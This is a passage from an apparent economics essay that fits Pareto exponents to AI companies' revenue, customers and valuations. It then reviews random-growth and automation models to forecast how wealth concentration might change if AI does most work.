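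The growth rates make longer forecasts much harder. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 1,368% higher than a year before. Its quarterly growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI's quarterly revenue also grew by about 50% going into the third quarter, but Landymore reports that its annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months, largely because of a disappointing new model. When revenue can double or stall within a few months, the companies' shares a year from now depend mostly on which of them keep growing, and the current exponent contains no information about that.

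You and Bye discuss whether the growth comes from better models or from more people using existing ones. Adoption of existing models should slow as the market fills up, while each large improvement in capability might start a new wave of growth. They point out that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the world economy in about six years, which they don't treat as a reasonable forecast. The market must therefore either slow down a great deal or become part of a very different economy. In either case, growth and exit rates would not be steady, as a stable exponent requires.

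### The customer side

There are many more customers than AI companies, so customer data can support a much more precise fit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* reports a finding by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, that the top 1% of customers provide 80% of enterprise revenue at both companies. This share has held steady as more businesses have started paying for AI. Putting 80% and 1% into the top-share formula gives an α of 1.05, close to Zipf's law.

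The 80% is limited evidence because it describes only spending by Ramp's customers, not the full accounts of OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp tracks over $100 billion of yearly spending by about 50,000 companies, but a very large buyer that doesn't use Ramp won't be in the data.

The formula also gives a value near 1 for almost any very concentrated group, as it did for American corporations. It assumes an unlimited population. With 10,000 customers whose spending followed an exact rank-size law, the top 100 would account for 80% of the total only if α were about 0.8.

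Anthropic's prospectus allows a more direct estimate, because it gives the number of customers above each of three revenue levels over the 12 months to September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports these counts in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

| Revenue from the customer | Customers | α between this level and the next |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | 11,900 | 0.80 |
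| $1 million or more | 1,900 | 0.88 |
| $10 million or more | 250 | |

Both values are below 1, so the tail of customers is heavier than Zipf's law over this range, but it evidently thins near the top, much as the tail of American employers does. No customer exceeded 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together made up about 25%. Extending the second value upwards would give a largest customer worth about $5.3 billion, or 15% of revenue, and a top five worth 32%.

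The same prospectus can also give an exponent of 1.05. Sacra reports that customers above $100,000 brought in $26.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each. That average is 22 times the threshold, which in a strict Pareto tail implies that exponent. This calculation assumes the tail has no upper limit, but an estimate from customer counts doesn't need that assumption. The agreement with Ramp's figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates rely on the same assumption to turn a high concentration into an exponent just above 1.

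The customer exponent, α, seems to have been stable over a few months. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic reported roughly 6,000 customers spending more than $100,000 and more than 1,000 spending over $1 million, according to PYMNTS, which implies an α of at most about 0.78. The number of large customers then nearly doubled, but α barely moved. This makes sense if spending rose by similar proportions in accounts of all sizes, because multiplying every account by the same number leaves α unchanged. By September, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had been then.

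The very largest customers' share of revenue has fallen, however. In 2025 two customers, Cursor and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, provided about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualised revenue. Sacra's figures imply that the five largest customers provided roughly 29% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and 21% in the third quarter. An exponent fitted to customers spending between $100,000 and $10 million would not have shown this decline.

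Most big companies have also barely begun to spend on AI. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that their spending on Anthropic was less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. If companies' AI spending eventually became proportional to their size, its tail would have the same exponent as the tail of company sizes, even if the two exponents differ today.

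This exponent describes who pays for AI. It would help predict how badly losing a few large accounts would hurt Anthropic, but it is of very little use for forecasting who receives the returns.

### Funding and valuations

Investors' valuations might be a better guide to the future, because they reflect the revenue that investors expect companies to earn later. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026), a report for the data company PitchBook, compares five privately held AI companies as of the end of February 2026.

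| Company | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $840 billion | $20 billion |
| Anthropic | $380 billion | $14 billion |
| xAI | $250 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Databricks | $134 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion | none |

The first three valuations are close to a Zipf ranking, which would give $840 billion, $420 billion and $280 billion. But the Hill estimate for all five companies, with the smallest as the threshold, is 0.43, and it doubles to 0.86 if we leave out Safe Superintelligence, a research company with nothing to sell. The list also has no natural cutoff. Rolfes excludes Google, Meta and Amazon because nobody can invest in or value their AI operations separately.

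Valuations were at least as unsteady as revenues. By the end of May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI's valuation three months earlier. Anthropic's valuation was about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November.

Funding is concentrated in the same two companies. Rolfes puts OpenAI's total at about $174 billion by the end of February, and PitchBook (2026) puts Anthropic's at $126.8 billion by June. Databricks, a data company, had raised $33 billion. As with revenue, the top two are similar in size, with a large drop after them. OpenAI raised $110 billion of its total in one round from Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, so a tail exponent fitted a week before that round would have been out of date soon after it.

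### Will the concentration last?

AI revenue may remain concentrated even if all these objections to the fits are correct. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but the developer can then sell it to any number of customers. A training cost of $10 billion would use up all the revenue of a firm with $10 billion in sales, but only a tenth of the revenue of a firm with $100 billion. The larger firm can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model.

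Anthropic's accounts partly fit this argument. Its spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. It then rose to 58% in the third quarter because the company had to rent extra capacity at short notice and high prices. Much of this spending goes on serving customers and grows with sales, so the scale economies are smaller than if training were the only large cost.

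AI could also favour large firms outside the AI industry. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, may greatly reduce the cost of coordinating a large organisation. Firms could then expand into many more markets, though a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power.

Economies of scale give good reason to expect a few firms to stay far ahead of the rest, but they are little help in estimating the Pareto exponent. A natural monopoly has only one firm, so there is no distribution of firm sizes to fit. If costs allow two or three firms, their relative sizes will depend on their products and prices. Someone persuaded by Vipra and Korinek would do better to forecast the number of leading developers directly.

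Some evidence also suggests that the leaders' positions are easy to challenge. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that AI will both create economies of scale and lower barriers to entry. Cursor went from $1 million to $2 billion in annual revenue in 26 months without starting from a leading model of its own. VentureBeat describes businesses moving to the newest models within weeks of their release, and Sacra reports that many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models appear. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the finance chief of one corporate buyer says, "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space".

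Competition has changed which company leads the market for business use of AI models, but a few companies still hold most of it. According to the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's share of business spending on direct access to models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Google had 21% in 2025, which brought the three companies' combined share to 88%.

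Price cuts and freely available models may do more. Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or around 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit prices. Epoch AI finds that the best of them trail the leading closed models by six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Four of the five best-performing open-weight models are Chinese, according to BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, and European companies including Siemens have been trying Chinese models in their own systems. Cursor built one of its models on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which lets it pay less to the leading developers.

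A six-month lag could protect the leaders' revenue if customers will pay a lot more for the best model, but it would protect them much less if older models became good enough for most work. So far customers have mostly paid for the best. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-July the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers many models, all came from Chinese companies. Yet China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI do. OpenRouter ranks models by the amount of text they process, and cheap models can process a lot of text for little money. AI use could therefore spread across many more suppliers while revenue stayed concentrated, and an exponent fitted to one would be a poor guide to the other.

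## Models of what sets the exponent, and what automation does to it

Past exponents have changed too much for a forecaster to extrapolate from them with confidence, and AI revenue is too new to give a stable one. A model could help if it explained what determines the exponent, α, and how automation would change it. Most models that produce Pareto tails rely on random growth, in which every fortune, income or firm grows each year by a random percentage that doesn't depend on its size.

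### From random percentages to a Pareto tail

Suppose many households start with equal wealth, and each year every household's wealth rises or falls at random, typically by about 20%. Percentage changes multiply, so their logarithms add up. After many years, the log of a household's wealth is the sum of many independent shocks. Such sums follow a bell curve, so wealth itself is lognormal. The curve also keeps getting wider:

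| Years since the start | Standard deviation of log wealth | Share of the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 2 | 37% |
| 400 | 4 | 95% |

In a simple random-growth model, every household has the same odds every year, so concentration depends only on how long the process has run. *A Schumpeterian Model of Top Income Inequality* (Jones and Kim, 2014) notes that random growth needs some "tweak" to stop the distribution from spreading out forever. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) considers two. In one, people die or retire and newcomers replace them near the bottom. In the other, a floor stops anyone from falling below a certain level. With either, the distribution can settle into a stationary shape with a Pareto tail.

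The simplest case has no randomness in growth at all. Every fortune starts at m and grows at rate g. Each year a fraction d of fortunes disappear, and new ones of size m replace them. The exponent then follows in three steps:

1. A fortune needs ln(x/m) ÷ g years to grow from m to x.
2. In a stationary population, the fraction of fortunes that are at least t years old is e^(−dt).
3. The fraction larger than x is therefore e^(−d × ln(x/m)/g), which equals (x/m)^(−d/g).

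This is a Pareto tail with α = d/g, which matches δ/μ in Jones's version. If g is 5% and d is 7%, α is 1.4. A fortune then doubles in 14 years and has a 38% chance of surviving that long. Growing a thousandfold takes 138 years, and about one fortune in 16,000 lasts that long. The richest households in this model are the ones whose fortunes happen to have survived longest. If g rose to 7%, α would be 1 and average wealth would have no finite long-run value.

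Random shocks make the tail heavier. Gabaix and colleagues give the exponent when log wealth grows by μ a year on average and yearly shocks to it have a standard deviation of s:

α = [−μ + √(μ² + 2ds²)] ÷ s²

If μ is zero, α reduces to √(2d)/s. If people leave after an average of 30 years, shocks of 10% a year give an α of 2.6, and shocks of 16% give 1.6. If the whole population were Pareto, that change would raise the top 1% share from 6% to 17%, even though typical growth is zero in both cases. AI could therefore raise concentration just by making incomes more volatile.

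A floor on wealth can produce a Pareto tail even if nobody drops out. If log wealth drifts down by 3% a year and annual shocks have a standard deviation of 20%, α is 2 × 0.03 ÷ 0.2², or 1.5. The drift keeps bringing households back to the floor, and the tail consists of those that have had a long run of good years.

### The capital share as an inverse exponent

The formula α = d/g does not explain why fortunes grow at rate g. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) derives g from how much an economy relies on capital. In its model, households save and earn wages that depend on their skills. Occasionally, a "dissipation shock" destroys all of a household's assets, leaving only its wage. The shock could represent a death without a bequest, an heir who spends everything or a business that fails. Machines do some tasks and workers do the rest, and automation extends the range of tasks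 machines can do.

Households build up wealth faster when it earns a higher return. If a household's total wealth includes the present value of its future wages, that total grows at the rate

g = (r − ρ)/θ

where r is the return on wealth, ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, and θ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending to postponing it.

Now let K be all the assets in the economy and w the yearly wage bill. Future wages are worth w/r today, so saving adds g × (K + w/r) to assets each year. Dissipation shocks arrive at rate p and destroy pK. In a stationary economy the two amounts are equal, which gives

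g = p × K ÷ (K + w/r) = p × rK ÷ (rK + w)

The last fraction is capital income divided by all income, which is the net capital share κ. So g = pκ. Fortunes disappear at rate p, so

α = d/g = p ÷ (pκ) = 1/κ, and η = κ

The inverse exponent equals the net capital share. The rate of dissipation shocks, which destroy fortunes, cancels out because the surviving fortunes must grow faster to maintain the same capital stock when shocks are more frequent.

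Automation changes κ, and therefore the return on wealth, r = ρ + θpκ. In the textbook model, the economy saves like a single household that never loses its wealth. If automation pushes the return above ρ, that household saves until the return falls back to ρ, so workers get all the productivity gains in the long run. In the model with dissipation shocks, people must keep rebuilding wealth from their wages, and they supply more capital only if the return stays higher. Automation therefore raises the return permanently, existing fortunes grow faster, and average wages may fall.

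The table uses the values of p and θ that Moll and colleagues chose for the United States, 4.5% a year and 2.

| κ | r − ρ (percentage points) | Growth of a fortune per year | α | Top 1% share within the tail | Top 0.1% share within the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.9% | 5 | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.8% | 2.5 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 2.7% | 1.67 | 16% | 6.3% |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 3.6% | 1.25 | 40% | 25% |

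If AI raised the net capital share κ from 0.2 to 0.8, the Pareto exponent α would fall from 5 to 1.25, and the top 1% share within the tail would rise from 2.5% to 40%. Each 0.2 increase in κ multiplies the top 1% share by 2.5 and the top 0.1% share by 4. Wage differences between households multiply all the top shares by the same constant, so they affect the level of concentration but not α. With full automation, both κ and α would approach 1.

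A more familiar reason to expect a higher capital share to increase inequality is that rich people own a lot of capital, so they gain when more income goes to capital, even if nobody's share of the assets changes. Moll and colleagues calculate that this effect is small. In 1980 the top 1% of American earners received about 8% of labour income and 15% of capital income, so each extra percentage point of κ would have raised their share of all income by only 0.07 points. At that rate, raising κ from 0.2 to 0.8 would add about 4 points. The increase in the table is much larger because capital ownership also becomes more concentrated, which happens only if returns and fortunes behave as the model assumes.

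### How well the model fits existing inequality

The baseline model badly underestimates current inequality. With κ at about 0.2, it gives η = 0.2, but Moll and colleagues put the actual value for top incomes at around 0.7. Under a full Pareto distribution, the top 1% would have 2.5% of income at η = 0.2 and 25% at η = 0.7. A forecaster who relied on η = κ would conclude that AI had to raise κ to 0.7 to produce the concentration that already exists.

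An extended version of the model adds investment risk, which the basic version lacks. Only 6.6% of households can invest in businesses, and their returns vary by 7.7% a year. The other households hold safe bonds, so investors can borrow from them and buy more capital than they could alone. Investors who have several good years in a row build wealth much faster than the average investor. In this version, a κ of 0.15 is enough to give η = 0.66.

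This improvement in fit makes extrapolation harder. For small values of κ, η is approximately proportional to κ in Moll and colleagues' model, and their parameter values make it about 4.4 times κ. If we extended that line, η would reach 1 and average wealth would become infinite at a κ of only 0.23, so the approximation cannot be used for an economy where κ is 0.8. The simple rule does give an answer there, but it does not match the present economy.

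For the past, they solved the full extended model with parameters set so that η was 0.54 in 1980, as in the data. They then assumed that the automation of routine jobs caused the entire rise in the capital share before depreciation, from 34.5% in 1980 to 42.8% in 2014. In the model's new long-run state, η is 0.65, so α falls from 1.85 to 1.54, and the top 1% share under a full Pareto distribution rises from 12% to 20%. They put the model's increase in η at about 75% of the observed increase in their introduction and at roughly 70% in their results section. Most of the model's increase, to 0.63, comes from faster accumulation, and the rest comes from investors taking more risk.

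The assumption that automation caused the whole rise in the capital share is generous, since Wossnig cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that housing and markups (prices above cost) explain much of the measured rise. Markups are the smaller problem for this result. In the extended model, markups and lower taxes on capital increase top inequality just as automation does if they have the same effect on the after-tax share of capital. An AI company's profits from market power would therefore count towards the relevant capital share. Housing is a bigger problem because the estimates of investors' returns exclude it.

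Falling interest rates do not necessarily contradict a theory based on rising returns. The long-run safe rate in the United States fell by about 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020, but Moll and colleagues find that the return on business capital rose by 1 to 2 points between 1970 and 2020. A lower safe rate also benefits wealthy investors who borrow. The tail depends on how much faster investors' wealth grows than the economy. Moll and colleagues measure this by a return gap, which they estimate rose by 1.5 to 3.5 points after 1980, compared with 1.2 points in their simulation.

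The model fits wages less well. In the model, capital income drives the gains at the top, but actual top earners also gained a lot from higher pay. Capital accounts for 30% to 70% of income growth at the very top, depending on the data. The model also gives income and wealth the same exponent, although wealth has a much heavier tail in the data. Moll and colleagues chose to match income, so their 0.65 is not a forecast for wealth.

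Taxes could matter as much as automation. In Wossnig's simulation, investment returns differ between households with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Without redistribution, the richest 1% hold about 24% of wealth, and the Gini coefficient is 0.63 on a scale from 0 (equality) to 1 (one person owns everything). A wealth tax lowers the Gini to about 0.15. An income tax that funds a universal basic income leaves the Gini almost unchanged, because it slows the growth of large fortunes much less than a wealth tax does.

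### Entrepreneurs and creative destruction

Jones and Kim explain top pay and business income rather than returns on wealth. Their "entrepreneurs" include start-up founders, authors, surgeons with a new technique and managers who have made a breakthrough. Each has a product that nobody else can sell, and their work to improve it and win customers makes their income grow at a random rate. Eventually someone else's idea makes the product obsolete and the high income ends. Economists call this creative destruction, and its rate is the exit rate d in α = d/g.

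Technology that raises the pay for skill by the same proportion for everyone in the tail leaves α unchanged. Suppose skill has a Pareto tail and AI doubles the pay for each unit of it. All top specialists would earn twice as much, and the tail's share of national income would rise, but the division of income within the tail would stay the same. To change α, something must affect growth or exit, or make pay rise more than in proportion to skill.

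In the model, α can fall because technology improves or because established firms are protected, and these have different effects on economic growth. By helping successful businesses find customers more quickly, the web raises g and lowers α. If the number of researchers is fixed, this has no effect on long-run economic growth, which depends on new ideas. If established firms use politics to block new ideas, both α and economic growth fall. More research raises d, which increases both.

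AI could plausibly raise both rates. A founder with AI tools might build a large business in a few years, and a rival with the same tools might replace it just as quickly. If g and d both double, α stays the same. A forecaster who expects AI to make successful businesses grow faster therefore also needs to forecast how soon rivals will replace them.

Jones and Kim estimated these rates from American tax records and another team's earnings data. In the version they fitted, some entrepreneurs begin in a phase of very fast growth that lasts a little over a year on average.

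| Period | Yearly growth in the fast phase | η in the model | η in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–81 | 24% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1988–90 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1995–96 | 44% | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Jones and Kim chose the length of the fast phase to fit the first row, so that row matches by construction. The model explains less than half of the increase by 1988–90. The last row is much closer, but its growth rate comes from the second data source, which may not be comparable with the first. Jones and Kim call the exercise suggestive.

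### A disputed exponent of 1.4

A model can also produce a realistic exponent by accident. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Roger Farmer simulated a million people who bet against each other every week for 300 years. They bet on a public event whose probability equals the population's average belief. Market prices give more weight to the beliefs of the rich, so some people can profit from the difference. When people die, newcomers with average wealth replace them. Bouchaud and Farmer reported a Pareto tail with an α of 1.4 and a Gini coefficient of 0.7, both close to real data. They also derived the exponent approximately from multiplicative growth with resets.

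Toda (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, a comment on the published version, disputes both the measurement and the derivation. The original program measured inequality only after averaging the wealth of each dynasty (a position that successive people occupy) over 250 dates spanning three centuries. This averaging cancels out much of the good and bad luck. Over 1,000 years, the same method would have given a Gini coefficient of 0.57. Real statistics compare households on one date, and the simulated Gini coefficient on one date is 0.88.

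Toda estimated the tail from a smaller simulation of 10,000 people. A regression on the averaged data gave an α of 1.38, but the same kind of regression on a single date gave 1.06, and the Hill estimator gave 0.92 for the richest 1%. The top 1% would hold 27% of all wealth with an α of 1.4 and 77% with 1.06.

The derivation also assumes that a person's growth rate doesn't depend on their wealth, but in this market it does, because prices depend on who is rich. When Toda put the model's parameters into the two formulas, they gave 1.04 and 1.0009 instead of 1.4.

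None of these figures is a corrected exponent. Average wealth in the simulated economy is fixed, which rules out a stable tail with an α of 1 or less, so the Hill estimate of 0.92 can't be the true exponent. Toda doesn't rule out a Pareto tail and accepts that disagreement between traders creates great inequality, but the agreement with real data came from the averaging. Matching one exponent is weak evidence for any of these models. The two earlier models were fitted to their starting exponents, so only their predictions of later changes test them.

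### How fast the tail moves

In the formula α = d/g, the exponent depends only on the ratio of the exit rate d to the growth rate g. Growth of 5% with exits of 7% gives the same exponent as growth of 50% with exits of 70%. How fast α reaches a new value, however, depends on how large the rates are.

Take the earlier example, in which AI raises growth from 4% to 5% a year while exits stay at 6%, and α eventually falls from 1.5 to 1.2. At first, though, all existing fortunes just grow one percentage point faster than before. This multiplies them all by the same factor, and so leaves the exponent among them unchanged. Only fortunes that started after the change follow the new distribution, and they need time to grow:

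| Size of fortune, as a multiple of the starting size | Years until the new α applies there |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14 |
| 10 | 46 |
| 100 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 138 |

α therefore changes last in the far tail. Someone who measured it only among the largest fortunes would see no change for decades, even though the number of people above any given high amount would have grown by about 35% after 20 years. So top shares can rise long before α changes there.

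Gabaix and colleagues prove that slow adjustment is a general feature of simple random growth. With working lives of 30 years, the distribution as a whole takes about 20 years to cover half the distance to its new shape. Average income takes 40 to 60 years, and the measures that depend most on the far tail take up to 100 years. Adding sudden large jumps in income doesn't speed up adjustment, and slows it further in the tail.

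They then tested whether larger lasting shocks to earnings could explain the rise in American inequality by increasing the variance of these shocks from 0.01 to 0.025, starting in 1973. In the data, η rose from 0.39 in 1973 to 0.66 in 2012. In the simulation, it hardly moved at first and stayed far below the observed values. The gap was smaller when they used only wages, but η still rose too slowly in the model.

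The same criticism applies to the automation model, as Moll and colleagues acknowledge. The increase from 0.54 to 0.65 is between two long-run states, and the model moves from one to the other much more slowly than American inequality did. So the model may explain 70% or 75% of the eventual size of the change without explaining why so much of it happened by 2014.

Gabaix and colleagues suggest two ways to make the tail change faster in their model. One is to let some people's incomes grow much faster than others' for a limited time. In their example, this phase lasts six years on average, and the fast growers' annual growth advantage over everyone else rises from 5 to 13 percentage points. The simulated tail then changes about as quickly as the real one. They had no precise estimates of how long such phases last, so the simulation shows only that this explanation is possible.

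The other way is a change that raises large incomes by a bigger percentage than small ones. Suppose every income in a tail with α = 1.5 is raised to the power 1.2 because the market now pays disproportionately more for the best performers. The exponent falls to 1.25 at once, without decades of accumulation, and under a full Pareto distribution the top 1% share rises from 21.5% to 40%. Wealth could change in a similar way if investors suddenly valued the largest companies much more highly relative to the others. Moll and colleagues mention changing asset prices, which their model leaves out, as a promising explanation for rapid changes in wealth inequality.

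If adjustment is slow, today's exponent remains a reasonable guide for a decade or two, even if AI greatly changes growth and exit rates. A forecast for 2035 should then keep α near its current value and focus on the share of total income the tail will receive. The formula η = κ would be misleading over that period. Even if κ rose to 0.8 overnight and fortunes immediately began to grow at the model's new rate of 3.6% a year, a new fortune would need 64 years to reach ten times its starting size. The 40% share in the earlier table would therefore arrive in the second half of this century at the earliest.

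If adjustment is fast, today's exponent could be out of date within a few years. Anthropic's yearly revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025, an increase that would take 92 years at 5% a year. The number of people with more than $50 billion has also nearly tripled since 2017. Both suggest that slow random growth describes the very top poorly. But such rapid growth also tends to end quickly. Jones and Kim estimate that more than half of the entrepreneurs in the fast phase leave it within a year. If AI lowered the exponent through a burst of fast growth, the exponent could therefore rise again once fewer people or firms were growing that fast.

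When Gabaix and colleagues include fast growers in their model, part of the change happens within a few years and the rest takes decades, because most people still move at the slower rate. An exponent measured soon after AI raised growth would then reflect the early change but miss much of what came later.

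## Three predictions for an economy in which AI does most of the work

If AI comes to do most of the work, nearly all income will go to people who own machines, software, land or shares. The three predictions are that the Pareto exponent α would then keep the value it had when the transition began, fall to about 1 and stop there, or never settle because inequality keeps growing. They differ mainly on whether large fortunes grow faster than small ones and whether anything breaks up the large ones.

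### The exponent stays the same

People without capital now catch up with those who have it mainly by working. The rich can buy machines but not the next generation of workers, which limits what they can own. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander discusses what might happen if neither were true. AI would do every job, including founding companies, so nobody could work their way up. Everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return. If people also saved at the same rate, all fortunes would grow by the same percentage, and the distribution of wealth would stay fixed however fast the economy grew.

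The exponent would stay fixed too. Suppose growth multiplies every fortune by c. A fortune is now above x only if it used to be above x/c, so the fraction of fortunes above x is

((x/c) ÷ m)^(−α) = (x ÷ cm)^(−α)

The threshold rises from m to cm, but α stays the same. Top shares don't change either, because c multiplies both the top fortunes and the total. Someone who owned a millionth of the world's wealth would still own a millionth after everyone's wealth had grown a thousandfold.

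A high return on capital is therefore not enough to increase inequality. Thomas Piketty, whose work made r > g famous (the return on capital, r, exceeds the economy's growth rate, g), points this out in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016). If all families behave alike, r > g implies nothing about how unequal wealth is. With a return of 5% and growth of 1%, each family reinvests a fifth of its capital income and spends the rest, so its wealth grows as fast as the economy.

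In the earlier random-growth example, raising growth from 4% to 5% lowered α from 1.5 to 1.2 because newcomers always started with the same wealth, so faster growth carried old fortunes further ahead of them. Faster growth has no such effect if newcomers' starting wealth grows along with everyone else's. *Heterogeneous Returns and Wealth Tax Neutrality* (2026) draws the same distinction: a uniform change in growth leaves the exponent unchanged, but in a model where some investors consistently do better than others, those investors dominate the tail and determine its exponent.

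Some of Alexander's objections do not undermine the argument. One is that large families will divide large fortunes, but if rich and poor families have the same number of children, every fortune shrinks by the same factor and α does not change.

Luck also changes α less than one might expect. Suppose wealth follows a full Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5, and everyone's wealth then goes through independent random shocks of 10% a year. After a century, the top 1% share would have risen from 21.5% to about 28%. The far tail would still have an α of 1.5, because most of the largest fortunes would have started out very large.

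Equal saving is a much less plausible assumption. Alexander imagines a thousandfold return in one year and a universal basic income of $50,000. Someone who invested half of that income would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent everything would have only the basic income. People born before the transition would also have centuries longer to compound their savings than people born after it. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments would tax large fortunes heavily enough to level them out, which would make the distribution more equal instead of leaving it fixed.

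Recent figures allow a rough test. According to UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026), total personal wealth grew by 10.8% in 2025. If every fortune had grown by that percentage and α was 1.3, the number of billionaires would have risen by 1.108^1.3 − 1, or 14%. Their combined wealth would also have risen by 14%, because the average fortune above a fixed cutoff depends only on α. UBS counted 13% more billionaires, close to the prediction, but their wealth rose by almost 25%. A fall in α from 1.30 to 1.26 would explain the difference. This is only one year, and the billionaire figures cover slightly different months and fewer countries, but the largest fortunes seem to have grown faster than the rest.

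### The exponent falls to about 1

In *Future Wealth Inequity*, the economist Robin Hanson expects a different outcome for a future economy of "ems", or computer emulations of human brains. Hanson notes that the Pareto exponent is near 1 for firms and cities but about 1.4 for individual wealth, and asks why. Firms and cities can work well at almost any size, and some last far longer than others. People have fairly similar lifespans and tend to spend more as they get richer, and their children often have quite different spending habits.

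Ems would not have these human limits. An em could live as long as it could pay for its hardware, and could keep the same spending habits throughout. Some ems would spend their wealth on copying themselves, but others would reinvest nearly all of it. Their fortunes would develop much as firms do now, so Hanson expects α to fall to about 1.

The argument needs owners who neither die nor squander their money, but they don't really have to be ems. Foundations and family trusts already come fairly close to meeting this condition. The rule that η equals the net capital share also gives an α of 1 under full automation, though by a different mechanism.

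Hanson estimates that this change would make the richest person about a hundred times richer, with 4% of world wealth instead of 0.04%. The top-share formula can reproduce both figures. In a population of N people, the richest person is the top fraction 1/N, and typically has N^(1/α) times the threshold m. The average person has αm/(α − 1). Dividing the largest fortune by N times the average gives

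largest holder's share = N^(1/α − 1) × (α − 1)/α

With 8.2 billion people and α = 1.4, the formula gives 0.042%. It fails at α = 1, where the Zipf ranking gives about 1/(ln N + 0.58), or 4.3%. It is also unreliable just above 1. At α = 1.01 it gives 0.8%, while summing the full ranking gives 3.8%. The next table therefore uses the full ranking. It takes world wealth to be $563 trillion.

| α | Richest person's share | Size of that fortune |
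|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.04% | $0.2 trillion |
| 1.3 | 0.12% | $0.7 trillion |
| 1.2 | 0.38% | $2.1 trillion |
| 1.1 | 1.3% | $7.3 trillion |
| 1.0 | 4.3% | $24 trillion |

The rest of the distribution would change just as much. With α = 1.4, the richest 9% of people own half of all wealth, while under an exact Zipf ranking about 68,000 people own half. Hanson adds that if the population then grew, wealth would become more concentrated overall, but the richest person's share would fall. With a hundred times as many people, that share would be 3.6%.

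The richest person's share of world wealth has already risen from about 0.04% to about 0.2%. When Hanson wrote, the largest fortune was about $75 billion, out of world wealth of $200 trillion. Elon Musk had $1.04 trillion on 5 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump* (2026). UBS counts about $518 trillion of wealth in 56 markets that hold over 92% of the world's total, so world wealth was at most about $563 trillion at the end of 2025. Putting Musk's share of about 0.2% into the formula gives an α of about 1.25.

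That doesn't mean α has fallen from 1.4 to 1.25, because the largest value in a Pareto sample varies enormously. If α were still 1.4, there would be about an 11% chance of a fortune at least this large. The gap between Musk and everyone else isn't extraordinary either. Burleigh (2026) calculates in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* that Musk could give $90 to everyone on Earth and still be the richest person, with $298 billion left. The second-richest person must therefore have less than $298 billion, so Musk has at least 3.5 times as much. A gap at least this wide would occur in about 17% of samples with α = 1.4.

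The largest fortune also changes too quickly to measure a slow trend. The Jerusalem Post's *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* reports that Musk had lost more than $600 billion from the peak within weeks. That loss was more than twice the share of world wealth that the formula predicts for the richest person at α = 1.4.

The comparison with firms suggests that 4% is too high even if Hanson is right about the mechanism. The largest American employer is far smaller than Zipf's law predicts, and if fortunes grew the way firms do, the largest fortunes might also be smaller than the law predicts. The change could also take most of a century, even for a fortune that grows five percentage points faster than total wealth.

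### Inequality grows without limit

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, predict that no Pareto exponent will last. They argue that the rich have not already come to own everything because capital has so far needed workers to use it. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. This has limited the effect of accumulation on income inequality.

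Robots that can work without people would remove this limit. Each additional robot would stay useful, and capital's share of income would approach 100%. Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They estimate well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies, because the richest 1% of households own 54% of these shares and the poorest half own 1%. Many poorer households have most of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation.

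According to Trammell and Patel, income inequality would still stabilise if everyone faced the same tax rate, had no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The Gini coefficient might then be 0.95. The highest income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all incomes followed a Pareto distribution, the Gini would equal 1/(2α − 1), so 0.95 would mean an α of 1.03, which is close to Hanson's forecast.

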